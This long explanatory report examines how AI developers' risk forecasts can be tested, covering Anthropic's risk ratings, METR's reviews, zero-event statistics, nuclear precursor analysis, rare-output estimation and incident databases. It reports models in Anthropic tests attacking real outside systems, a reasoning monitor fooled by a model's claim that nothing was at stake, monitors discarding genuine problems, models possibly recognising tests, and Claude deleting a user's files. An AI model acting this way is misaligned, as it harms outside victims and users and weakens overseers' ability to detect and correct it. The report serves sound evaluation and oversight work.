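All four incidents in Anthropic's tests happened without the safeguards used for customers, so they do not count against forecasts for public use. When Anthropic tested whether those safeguards would have helped, it found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Another safeguard, which checks actions by its coding agent, would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A safeguard can therefore fail for the same reason that the model misbehaves, so a developer cannot estimate the combined risk by multiplying the model's failure rate by the safeguard's.

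The incidents matter more for Anthropic's own risk rating in the August report, which covers use inside the company as well as public release. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use. However, the hacking tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems, so an attack on outsiders from there does not prove that the model could evade the controls inside the company.

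Mowshowitz nevertheless sees a problem for Anthropic's argument that it would notice dangerous behaviour. The company discovered that its models had internet access in these tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic monitors internal use more closely, but not completely. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it discarded most of the genuine problems in two of Anthropic's tests.

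Anthropic's February assessment did not cover exposure through the contractor platforms, just as a forecast based on ChatGPT conversations does not cover other products. Such omissions are more serious in a company-wide claim about catastrophic risk, because a developer cannot call the total risk very low if it has not considered an important part of its activity.

### What METR's reviews found

METR agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's argument. It was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

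Later events supported that suspicion. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as serious as that in the hacking tests, which shows that the checks were less sensitive than the company had believed. This does not show that Opus 4.6 had secret long-term goals, and Anthropic found no evidence in the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to avoid oversight.

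METR was more critical of another part of the company-wide February report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on an employee survey. In May, METR objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answers too coarse and its wording problematic. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

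METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating from that evidence alone. It still agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. After considering Anthropic's planned changes, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

METR had also objected that AI could greatly accelerate its own development before fully automating it. This became the main point of disagreement about the August report. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is crossed when automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company believed that its models had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models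 had already crossed the threshold. Disagreement among experts about whether the threshold has been crossed makes it less useful as an early warning.

METR's access to information from Anthropic has varied. For the August misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. For the later review of automated research, METR also received extensive private data. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the hacking incidents separately, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts.

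### How much does a quiet period prove?

In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents". The lack of major incidents was reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause a visible incident in that time.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer initially sees a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that a safe model would never cause a major incident. After several quiet weeks, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that the model is dangerous:

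| Chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident by now | Revised chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

For many of Anthropic's eight pathways, the first row is probably the most realistic. A model that hid back doors in code or quietly did poor safety research would probably not cause an obvious incident within weeks. A model with long-term goals might also wait for a better opportunity. Weeks without an incident are stronger evidence against crude misbehaviour that would affect many users straight away.

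They may also be better evidence about capabilities. Millions of people can try a public model, and some would have good reason to announce that it had automated their work. This makes METR's point about automated research fairly persuasive, although a company might keep such a breakthrough secret.

The January incident happened in testing, so it did not contradict METR's remark, which was about public use. But it shows another limit, because an early version of the same model had already attacked real systems, and neither the victims' complaints nor the company's checks had revealed this. A reviewer who relies on an absence of reports needs to know who would have noticed an incident and whether they would have reported it. How long an incident-free period must be to rule out a given rate is a separate statistical question.

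### Is the process working, or are the ratings too vague?

Anthropic's revisions arguably show the process working as it should. The company raised a current rating, corrected a past one and published embarrassing mistakes that outsiders would probably not have discovered. It began its search within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and preparing for METR's review led it to the fourth incident. Mowshowitz disputes much of Anthropic's reasoning but still regards the August report as good news overall because it revealed so much.

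But being willing to revise estimates does not show that they were accurate. Both changes to "low" were upward, so Anthropic's first estimates may tend to be too optimistic. Two revisions are too few to establish this, and both followed the discovery of problems nobody had been looking for. A longer record would help if Anthropic kept its old ratings visible and explained each change.

A more basic objection is that almost nothing could prove the ratings wrong. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would lean towards "medium" for misalignment. METR similarly complained that Anthropic had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. A rating can also change when the evidence has barely changed, as in August, when Anthropic chose "low" while maintaining that its arguments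 probably still supported "very low".

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply when AI could "significantly help" people who wanted to build them, and now applies when AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledges that the company's models may provide significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since help with routine tasks is less worrying than replacing a rare expert. But comparing conclusions from before and after the change requires applying the same threshold to both.

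On balance, the incidents are much better evidence about some of the reasons behind the ratings than about the ratings themselves. Anthropic had assumed that its biological filters covered the relevant traffic, and they did not. Its checks before release also missed serious misbehaviour. These failures justify less confidence in the overall conclusion, but they do not show that "very low" was the wrong description of the chance of catastrophe, because the company never said how high a chance could be and still count as "very low".

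Putting a number on a risk makes the claim clearer, but not necessarily testable. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave numerical estimates for novel biological weapons. It put the chance that a given group would attempt to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance of a deliberate or accidental release after that at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these and allowing for ten such groups gives a risk of between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. Although the higher figure is 400 times the lower one, a decade without a catastrophe would do little to show which was more accurate, because the chance of such a decade is 98% under the higher estimate and 99.995% under the lower.

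## What can be tested when the harm is rare or has never occurred?

A short calculation shows how much activity without an incident it takes to rule out a given rate of harm.

### What zero events prove

Suppose a developer reviews N agent tasks and finds no data leaks. If every task has the same chance p of a leak and the tasks are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit follows in four steps:

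1. Set (1 − p)^N = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so N × p ≈ 3.
4. The upper bound is therefore p ≈ 3/N.

After 100,000 tasks without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

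Many AI tests are small by this standard. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. That result puts the upper bound at about 107 cases per 100,000 runs, which is consistent with more than 1,000 cases a day at a company that runs a million similar tasks daily.

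After 2,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, so the upper bound is not a best guess. Only other evidence can show which rate is more plausible. Bayesian statisticians express that evidence as a prior and combine it with the test results, much as actuaries use credibility to combine a group's claims with a wider average. Some priors are meant to represent complete ignorance, but two common ones give different estimates here, 0.050% and 0.025%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting real information into the prior instead. They also warn that using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, if a developer tested its old model 2,000 times and its new one 100,000 times, with no failures in either, the new model's bound would be 50 times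 lower only because it was tested more.

The rule also applies to time. After three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is 3/3, or one a year, so those three years are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose one expert expects 0.001 catastrophes a year and another expects 0.1. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.003) = 0.997 under the first estimate and e^(−0.3) = 0.741 under the second. Three such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.35 to 1, and someone who began with equal confidence in both would now give the lower one a probability of 57%. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 after about 30 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe within the first three years would favour the higher estimate by about 87 to 1.

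### How many events does a test need?

When some events do occur, the question is whether there are enough of them to reveal an error. A common rule is to reject a forecast as too low if it gave less than a 5% chance of a count at least as high as the actual one. The table shows how often this test would detect that the true rate was two or ten times the forecast, if events are independent:

| Events expected under the forecast | Count needed to reject it | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Chance of detecting a tenfold rate |
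|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 14% | 99% |
| 5 | 10 | 54% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 16 | 84% | Over 99% |

Statisticians usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the error they are looking for (80% power). To detect a true rate twice the forecast, a developer therefore needs a sample in which it expects about ten events. To show that a forecast was too high, it needs at least three expected events, because with fewer, a count of zero would not be surprising even if the forecast were correct.

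If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, developers would have to review ten million conversations to expect to find ten cases. Deployment simulation would not help, because it cannot reliably measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. Developers can instead study near misses, extrapolate from more common outputs or split the risk into steps, but all of these methods replace missing data with assumptions.

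### Counting near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied near misses at nuclear power plants since 1979. An expert committee had recommended in 1978 that the NRC use more operating data to assess risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the recommendation more urgent.

The NRC's analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. If a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, they take the power cut as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the back-up generators and cooling systems would also have failed. If equipment was broken but no emergency occurred, they calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000 (*Accident Sequence Precursor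 Program Summary Description*, 2024).

In one of these events, at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. The most recent significant precursor on its 2024 list was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where inspectors found several faults, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. The estimated chance of core damage there was 0.6%.

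Most reports describe much less serious problems. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which 24 advanced past the first screening and nine proved to be precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth precursor.

Analysts can turn these results into an accident rate. Suppose 100 reactors run for a year and have two precursors, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and one with a 1 in 5,000 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.0012, and dividing by 100 reactor-years gives a rate of 1.2 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 gave an estimate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000, about 14 times lower. The 1969 to 1979 estimate includes Three Mile Island,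 so it is not based only on near misses.

The weak point is the model that supplies the conditional probabilities. Nobody can directly observe a 1 in 5,000 chance of core damage. If the model overlooks a way for two safety systems to fail together, every estimate that should include that failure will be too low. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but also 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically assess or knew too little about.

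The NRC has changed its models and screening rules many times, and Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports. The NRC thinks it probably undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, although its simpler calculations may have exaggerated how serious some were. It still believes safety has improved considerably, but treats the precursor data as only one source of evidence.

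Even a consistent count can be misleading. Plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If the number of minor precursors had halved, the total risk would have fallen by less than a fifth.

AI developers could also count near misses to see whether they are becoming more common, but they can't convert the count into a probability of catastrophe because they have no accepted model of how likely a near miss is to lead to one. The count could also rise because monitoring has improved. The NRC has less trouble with this because it keeps inspectors at every site and the law requires plants to report. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

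### Extrapolating from common outputs to rare ones

A language model can give different replies to the same request, so a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen when people send many more requests.

Their method relies on a pattern in the most dangerous requests. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 requests, the threshold for the riskiest 1% is a 1 in 10^6 chance of a harmful reply, and for the riskiest 0.1% it is 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will fall by another third each time requests become ten times rarer:

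| Riskiest request in about | Exponent | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The test might produce no harmful replies, yet it implies that some request among 100,000 will get one about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

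They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small samples to predict how risky the riskiest request in larger samples would be. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than that of any harmful reply.

Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict results for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

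Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of a harmful reply to one particular request. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its replies and then correct for the change. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

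Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated chance that the original model writes a harmful reply is then 100 × 0.0001 / 500, or 2 in 100,000. Finding one by sampling the original model directly would take about 50,000 attempts on average.

The researchers compared the method with direct sampling on five small open models and found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. They also showed that testing a single reply can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts at each request.

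Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another AI model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people ask the same thing.

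The very low estimates are the least well tested. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm a probability of 1 in a million. They accurately predicted the risk from unseen requests, but those were new wordings of the same 309 questions, not questions on new subjects. The method also needs access to the model's weights. The experiments used an AI judge and single replies from models without extended reasoning.

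A newer method by Reichherzer and colleagues uses two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. It reverses the effect of the training until failures become common, then works back to the original failure rate. The estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, and the method worked for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. Most developers have both versions of their own models, so the method should be practical for them. But the altered model may not fail in all the ways the original does. Correcting the weights also sometimes gave very inaccurate results when failures took several forms.

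Estimating the probability of even rarer outputs requires stronger assumptions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) proposes fitting a statistical distribution to a model's internal activity and using it to calculate the chance of an output that nobody has seen. One version assumes that uncorrelated parts of that activity are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, points out that this assumption can bias the estimate, because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other.

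Extrapolation works best if future requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies or users who find entirely new uses. A developer could partly check its forecasts after release. If it used 1,000 test requests to predict the riskiest of a million, it could compare that prediction with real use after 10,000 and 100,000 requests, and revise the prediction before reaching a million.

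### Splitting a risk into steps

A rare disaster often requires several more common things to happen first. Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack therefore use estimates of factors such as the number of criminal groups, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes. Experts estimate these factors for attackers with and without help from AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

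Here is an invented forecast for one year:

| Step | Share that reach it | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Groups try to use the model to attack hospitals | | 100 |
| They get past its safeguards | 10% | 10 |
| They shut down a hospital's systems | 5% | 0.5 |

If the developer could identify these groups, it could test the first step well with a year of data, and would probably notice if twice as many groups as expected were getting past the safeguards. The last step would still be almost untested. The developer could measure success rates on a simulated hospital network, but real hospitals might be easier or harder to attack.

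Nuclear analysts have better data for many of their steps because plants regularly start their back-up equipment to test it. Sattison explains that the early precursor studies estimated failure probabilities from how many times the equipment had to work and how many times it failed.

Multiplying average rates can also give the wrong answer, even if each average is correct, when the groups most likely to get past the safeguards are also the most able to do damage. Suppose ten of the 100 groups are highly skilled. Half of them get past the safeguards, and 41% could shut down a hospital. Of the other 90 groups, five get past the safeguards and 1% could shut down a hospital. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the expected number of successful attacks is 5 × 0.41 + 5 × 0.01 = 2.1, about four times the forecast.

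When there is no data for a step in a risk model, modellers ask experts to estimate it. They typically ask each expert for a range and the reasons for it, show the group everyone's answers anonymously, and then let people revise their own. They can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them. This helps, but someone who knows how often past attacks succeeded may still misjudge how much a new AI model will help attackers. Experts who have read the same research may also make the same mistake, so close agreement among them doesn't prove them right.

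The model also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of, but near misses can reveal some of these routes. According to NRC (1999), one aim of the precursor programme is to provide a partial check on the accident scenarios that risk models predict. If a serious near miss fits none of them, the model is probably incomplete. AI developers could use incidents in the same way, even if they can't calculate how close each one came to catastrophe.

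### When a warning prevents the harm

A forecast can prove wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a developer predicts that criminals will use its model to take over 40 bank accounts next quarter. The developer then adds a filter that it expects to stop 90% of attempts, and only five takeovers occur.

With the filter in place, the developer should have expected four takeovers. Five occurred, so the actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) is 1.25, and the difference could easily be chance. Against the original forecast of 40, which assumed no filter, the A/E is only about 0.13, which makes the warning look badly exaggerated. The developer can make this comparison fairly only if it records both forecasts before release, one with the filter and one without.

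Five takeovers would still not prove that the original forecast was right, because there might have been only 20 attempts, of which the filter stopped 75%. If the filter's log shows 37 blocked attempts, then there were 42 attempts including the five that succeeded, and the filter stopped 88% of them. That would support both parts of the forecast. The log is imperfect evidence, because one criminal might try ten times and others might not try at all once they hear about the filter.

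Without such records, a developer could explain away almost any false alarm by crediting its safeguards. The developer could test this claim by running past requests through a copy of the system without the new filter. Switching the filter off for some randomly chosen users would give better evidence, but this would be unacceptable when the potential harm is serious.

The nuclear figures have the same ambiguity. The estimated accident rate fell sharply after Three Mile Island, when regulators required many changes to plants. Sattison attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and additional protection, so the later figure doesn't show that the earlier one was too high for the plants as they were in the 1970s.

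### One cause, many incidents

All the calculations so far treat events as independent, but AI failures often share a cause. Millions of people may use the same model, so a faulty update can affect all of them on the same day. A successful way to bypass the safeguards can also spread quickly online.

If a developer finds 100 independent incidents in a quarter, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 81 to 122. If the incidents instead came from five separate faults that each caused 20, there are only five independent events. The 95% interval for the expected number of faults is about 1.6 to 11.7, or about 32 to 233 incidents. The developer then knows much less about next quarter than if all 100 incidents were independent.

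Clustering also makes a quiet period less reassuring. Imagine two products, each with a million users and one expected incident a year:

- In the first, every user independently has a 1 in a million chance of an incident. The chance of a year without incidents is 37%.
- In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that affects 1,000 users at once. The chance of a year without incidents is 99.9%.

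A year without incidents is modest evidence that the first product is safer than expected, but almost no evidence about the second. If the main danger is a bad update, the developer should apply the rule of three to updates instead of conversations. Twenty updates without a serious fault would give an upper bound of about 15% per update, even if users had held a billion conversations over the same period.

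Developers can partly account for incidents that share a cause by grouping them and reporting both the number of incidents and the number of groups. They can also check whether counts vary more from week to week than they would if incidents were independent, and widen their uncertainty intervals if so. But past data cannot show the size of a cluster that has never happened.

### What can a year of experience refute?

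Whether a year is long enough depends mainly on how many independent events the estimate implies and whether anyone would notice them:

| Type of estimate | What could refute it within a year |
|---|---|
| A rate that implies at least ten independent events in the reviewed sample | A true rate twice as high would usually be obvious |
| A rate that implies about one event | Only a much larger error, such as a tenfold underestimate |
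| A claim that a safeguard covers all use | One confirmed gap |
| A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability | One convincing demonstration |
| A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe | In practice, only a catastrophe |

Most forecasts of everyday misbehaviour belong in the first row. Experience can show that they are too high or too low if the developer fixes the safeguards and the counting method in advance. Claims about safeguards and capabilities are easier to refute than to confirm.

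A year of experience can test the assumptions behind estimates of catastrophic risk, such as how many people attempt serious misuse and how often safeguards stop them, but it can't settle disagreements about the risk itself.

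## How much misuse and failure do current records capture?

Calculating an actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) requires a count of what happened. Developers can count behaviour in their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4's replies. For harm in the wider world, the available counts come from incident databases, developers' misuse reports and government agencies. Their totals range from a few dozen to almost 19,000, mainly because they count different things. Nobody knows what share of all incidents any of them covers.

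### Who records a case?

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects reports of harms and near misses from around the world. Anyone can submit a report, and editors accept or reject it under rules that expand as new kinds of cases appear.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to identify AI incidents and hazards in news reports, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Incidents are events that led to harm, and hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

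Developers search their own platforms for rule-breaking users, ban accounts and publish selected cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears about attacks mostly from the affected organisations and helps with the more serious ones.

| Record | Who enters a case | What counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | A reported harm or near miss involving AI | Highest ID number 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
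| OECD monitor | Language models | A news event involving actual or plausible harm from AI | About 18,935 by 10 November 2026 |
| Developers' misuse reports | The developer's own staff | A breach of the company's usage policy | No combined total |
| NCSC | Agency staff | A cyber incident that the agency helps to manage | Over 200 affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 |

The NCSC's infrastructure figure, from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and its wider count of incidents both cover attacks of every kind, and neither measures how many of the attackers used AI. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. It classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 a year earlier, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*.

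Developers' figures are hard to add together because they count different things. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can be a handful of people or a large organisation. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, and one fraudster may open dozens of accounts.

Some sources also overlap completely. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker adds useful categories but no new incidents.

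### Why the totals are not rates

None of these records includes how much each system is used. At least ten of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 have ChatGPT in their titles. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than other chatbots, because far more people use it than use most of its rivals.

The totals also depend on where people look. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

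This makes trends difficult to interpret. The database added 101 ID numbers from August to October 2025 and 108 in the next three months, according to Atherton's earlier roundups. It added 148 from May to July 2026, but some of those describe events from as early as 2020, so the increase may not reflect a similar rise in incidents. Counts for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. A chart of incidents by year is therefore still incomplete for the latest years.

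Entries also vary widely in size. The database has a separate incident for each of two Florida families that scammers targeted with fake pictures of their missing dogs. But it has only one incident for an investment scam network that used 15,500 web domains, and one for a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* records a wider range of events. Its entries for 10 November cover a British fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The last two are hazards, but the headline total includes them.

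The monitor can also count one event several times. It adds news articles to an existing entry for four days, after which new coverage is likely to get a separate entry. Another entry for 10 November is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, and the monitor classed it as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. If the monitor also recorded the breach when it first made the news, the total includes it twice.

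Even the pace of additions is unclear. The total grew by about 22 a day between late April, when it was about 14,557, and 10 November. The OECD's description of its method gives an average of around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

One way to adjust for growing press interest is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation on the OECD data, found that reported incidents were increasing but remained stable relative to all AI-related events in the news. This ratio is a useful check on alarming headlines, but it doesn't account for how much people are exposed to AI. If a stock market crash doubled the amount of AI news, the ratio would fall even if AI were causing just as much harm.

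### When better detection looks like more misuse

Suppose 10,000 people misuse a model each quarter and the developer catches 20% of them. These are some ways the next quarter might go:

| What changes | People misusing the model | Share caught | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Misuse doubles | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Detection doubles | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
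| Misuse falls by a quarter and detection doubles | 7,500 | 40% | 3,000 |

The second and third rows give the same count. In the last row, recorded cases rise by half while misuse falls. If the developer had forecast 2,000 cases, its A/E would be 1.5 and it might wrongly conclude that its safeguards were getting worse.

Real counts can change much more than this. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI sent 947 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. In the meantime, OpenAI expanded its capacity to review reports, let users upload images in more of its products and gained many new users. Misuse may have increased too, but we can't tell from the reports alone by how much.

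As with OpenAI's changed grader, running the old detector alongside the new one would partly separate these effects. If the new detector finds 4,000 cases and the old one finds 1,900 of them, the comparable count has fallen from 2,000 to 1,900. This comparison can still mislead if offenders have learned to evade the old detector.

### Why misuse is harder to count than failure

When a system fails during ordinary use, the user often notices, knows which product was responsible, and has reason to complain. In November 2026, for example, the OECD monitor recorded that Claude had deleted a law professor's lecture notes while editing his files.

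People who misuse a model try to avoid attention. Their victims may never learn that AI was involved, since a fraudulent email carries no record of who or what wrote it. Even if investigators find signs of AI, they may not be able to identify the model.

The NCSC's November 2026 warning shows how little a count can capture. The agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out many of the steps in a hack. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. The NCSC named six of them, and Artex got the most attention.

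Knowing the framework does not show which model it used. The NCSC blamed the rise largely on attackers combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. If attackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, its developer has no log of what they did. If they go through a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account.

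The NCSC's warning is fairly good evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased, but it can't be used to test any developer's forecast because it gave no number of attacks and no breakdown by model. Suppose the NCSC had counted 100 attacks and traced 15 to one developer's model and 15 to other models. The remaining 70 could have involved any model, so the first developer's true total would be between 15 and 85. If that developer had forecast 40, its ratio of actual to expected attacks (A/E) could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1.

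Three weeks earlier, British officials had warned of a coming surge in cyberattacks but said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered security flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may refer to slightly different things. But if the rise did begin in September, anyone comparing a forecast with the known attacks in early November would have had an incomplete count.

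Future counts may be even less complete. The NCSC said the frameworks are currently noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. Recorded attacks could then fall even if the total number of attacks rose.

Developers' reports also miss some misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. If a developer improves its monitoring, some offenders may therefore switch to other models. The developer would then count less misuse, but some of the harm would continue unrecorded.

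*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model, partly because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents themselves. It cites University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The companies whose machines such a worm infected might have the only records of it.

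### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

The overlap between two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release a catch of fish, then later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one source lists 60 cases of AI-assisted fraud, another lists 40, and 12 cases are on both lists:

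1. The first source found 12 of the second source's 40 cases, or 30%.
2. If those 40 are typical of all cases, the first source found about 30% of the total.
3. Its 60 cases are therefore about 30% of the total, which gives 60/0.30 = 200.

The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The lists contain 88 different cases between them, so about 112 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard formula that corrects for small samples gives about 191, with a 95% interval from roughly 117 to 265.

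The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This often fails because both sources notice the same prominent cases. Imagine that 50 of the 200 frauds are newsworthy and 150 are obscure:

| | Newsworthy (50) | Obscure (150) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source finds | 30 (60%) | 30 (20%) | 60 |
| Second source finds | 25 (50%) | 15 (10%) | 40 |
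| On both lists | 15 | 3 | 18 |

The estimate is now 60 × 40 / 18, or about 133, which misses a third of the cases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would probably have this problem because both rely heavily on news reports. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be an extreme example. Every case in the tracker would also be in the database, so the formula would wrongly suggest that the database was complete.

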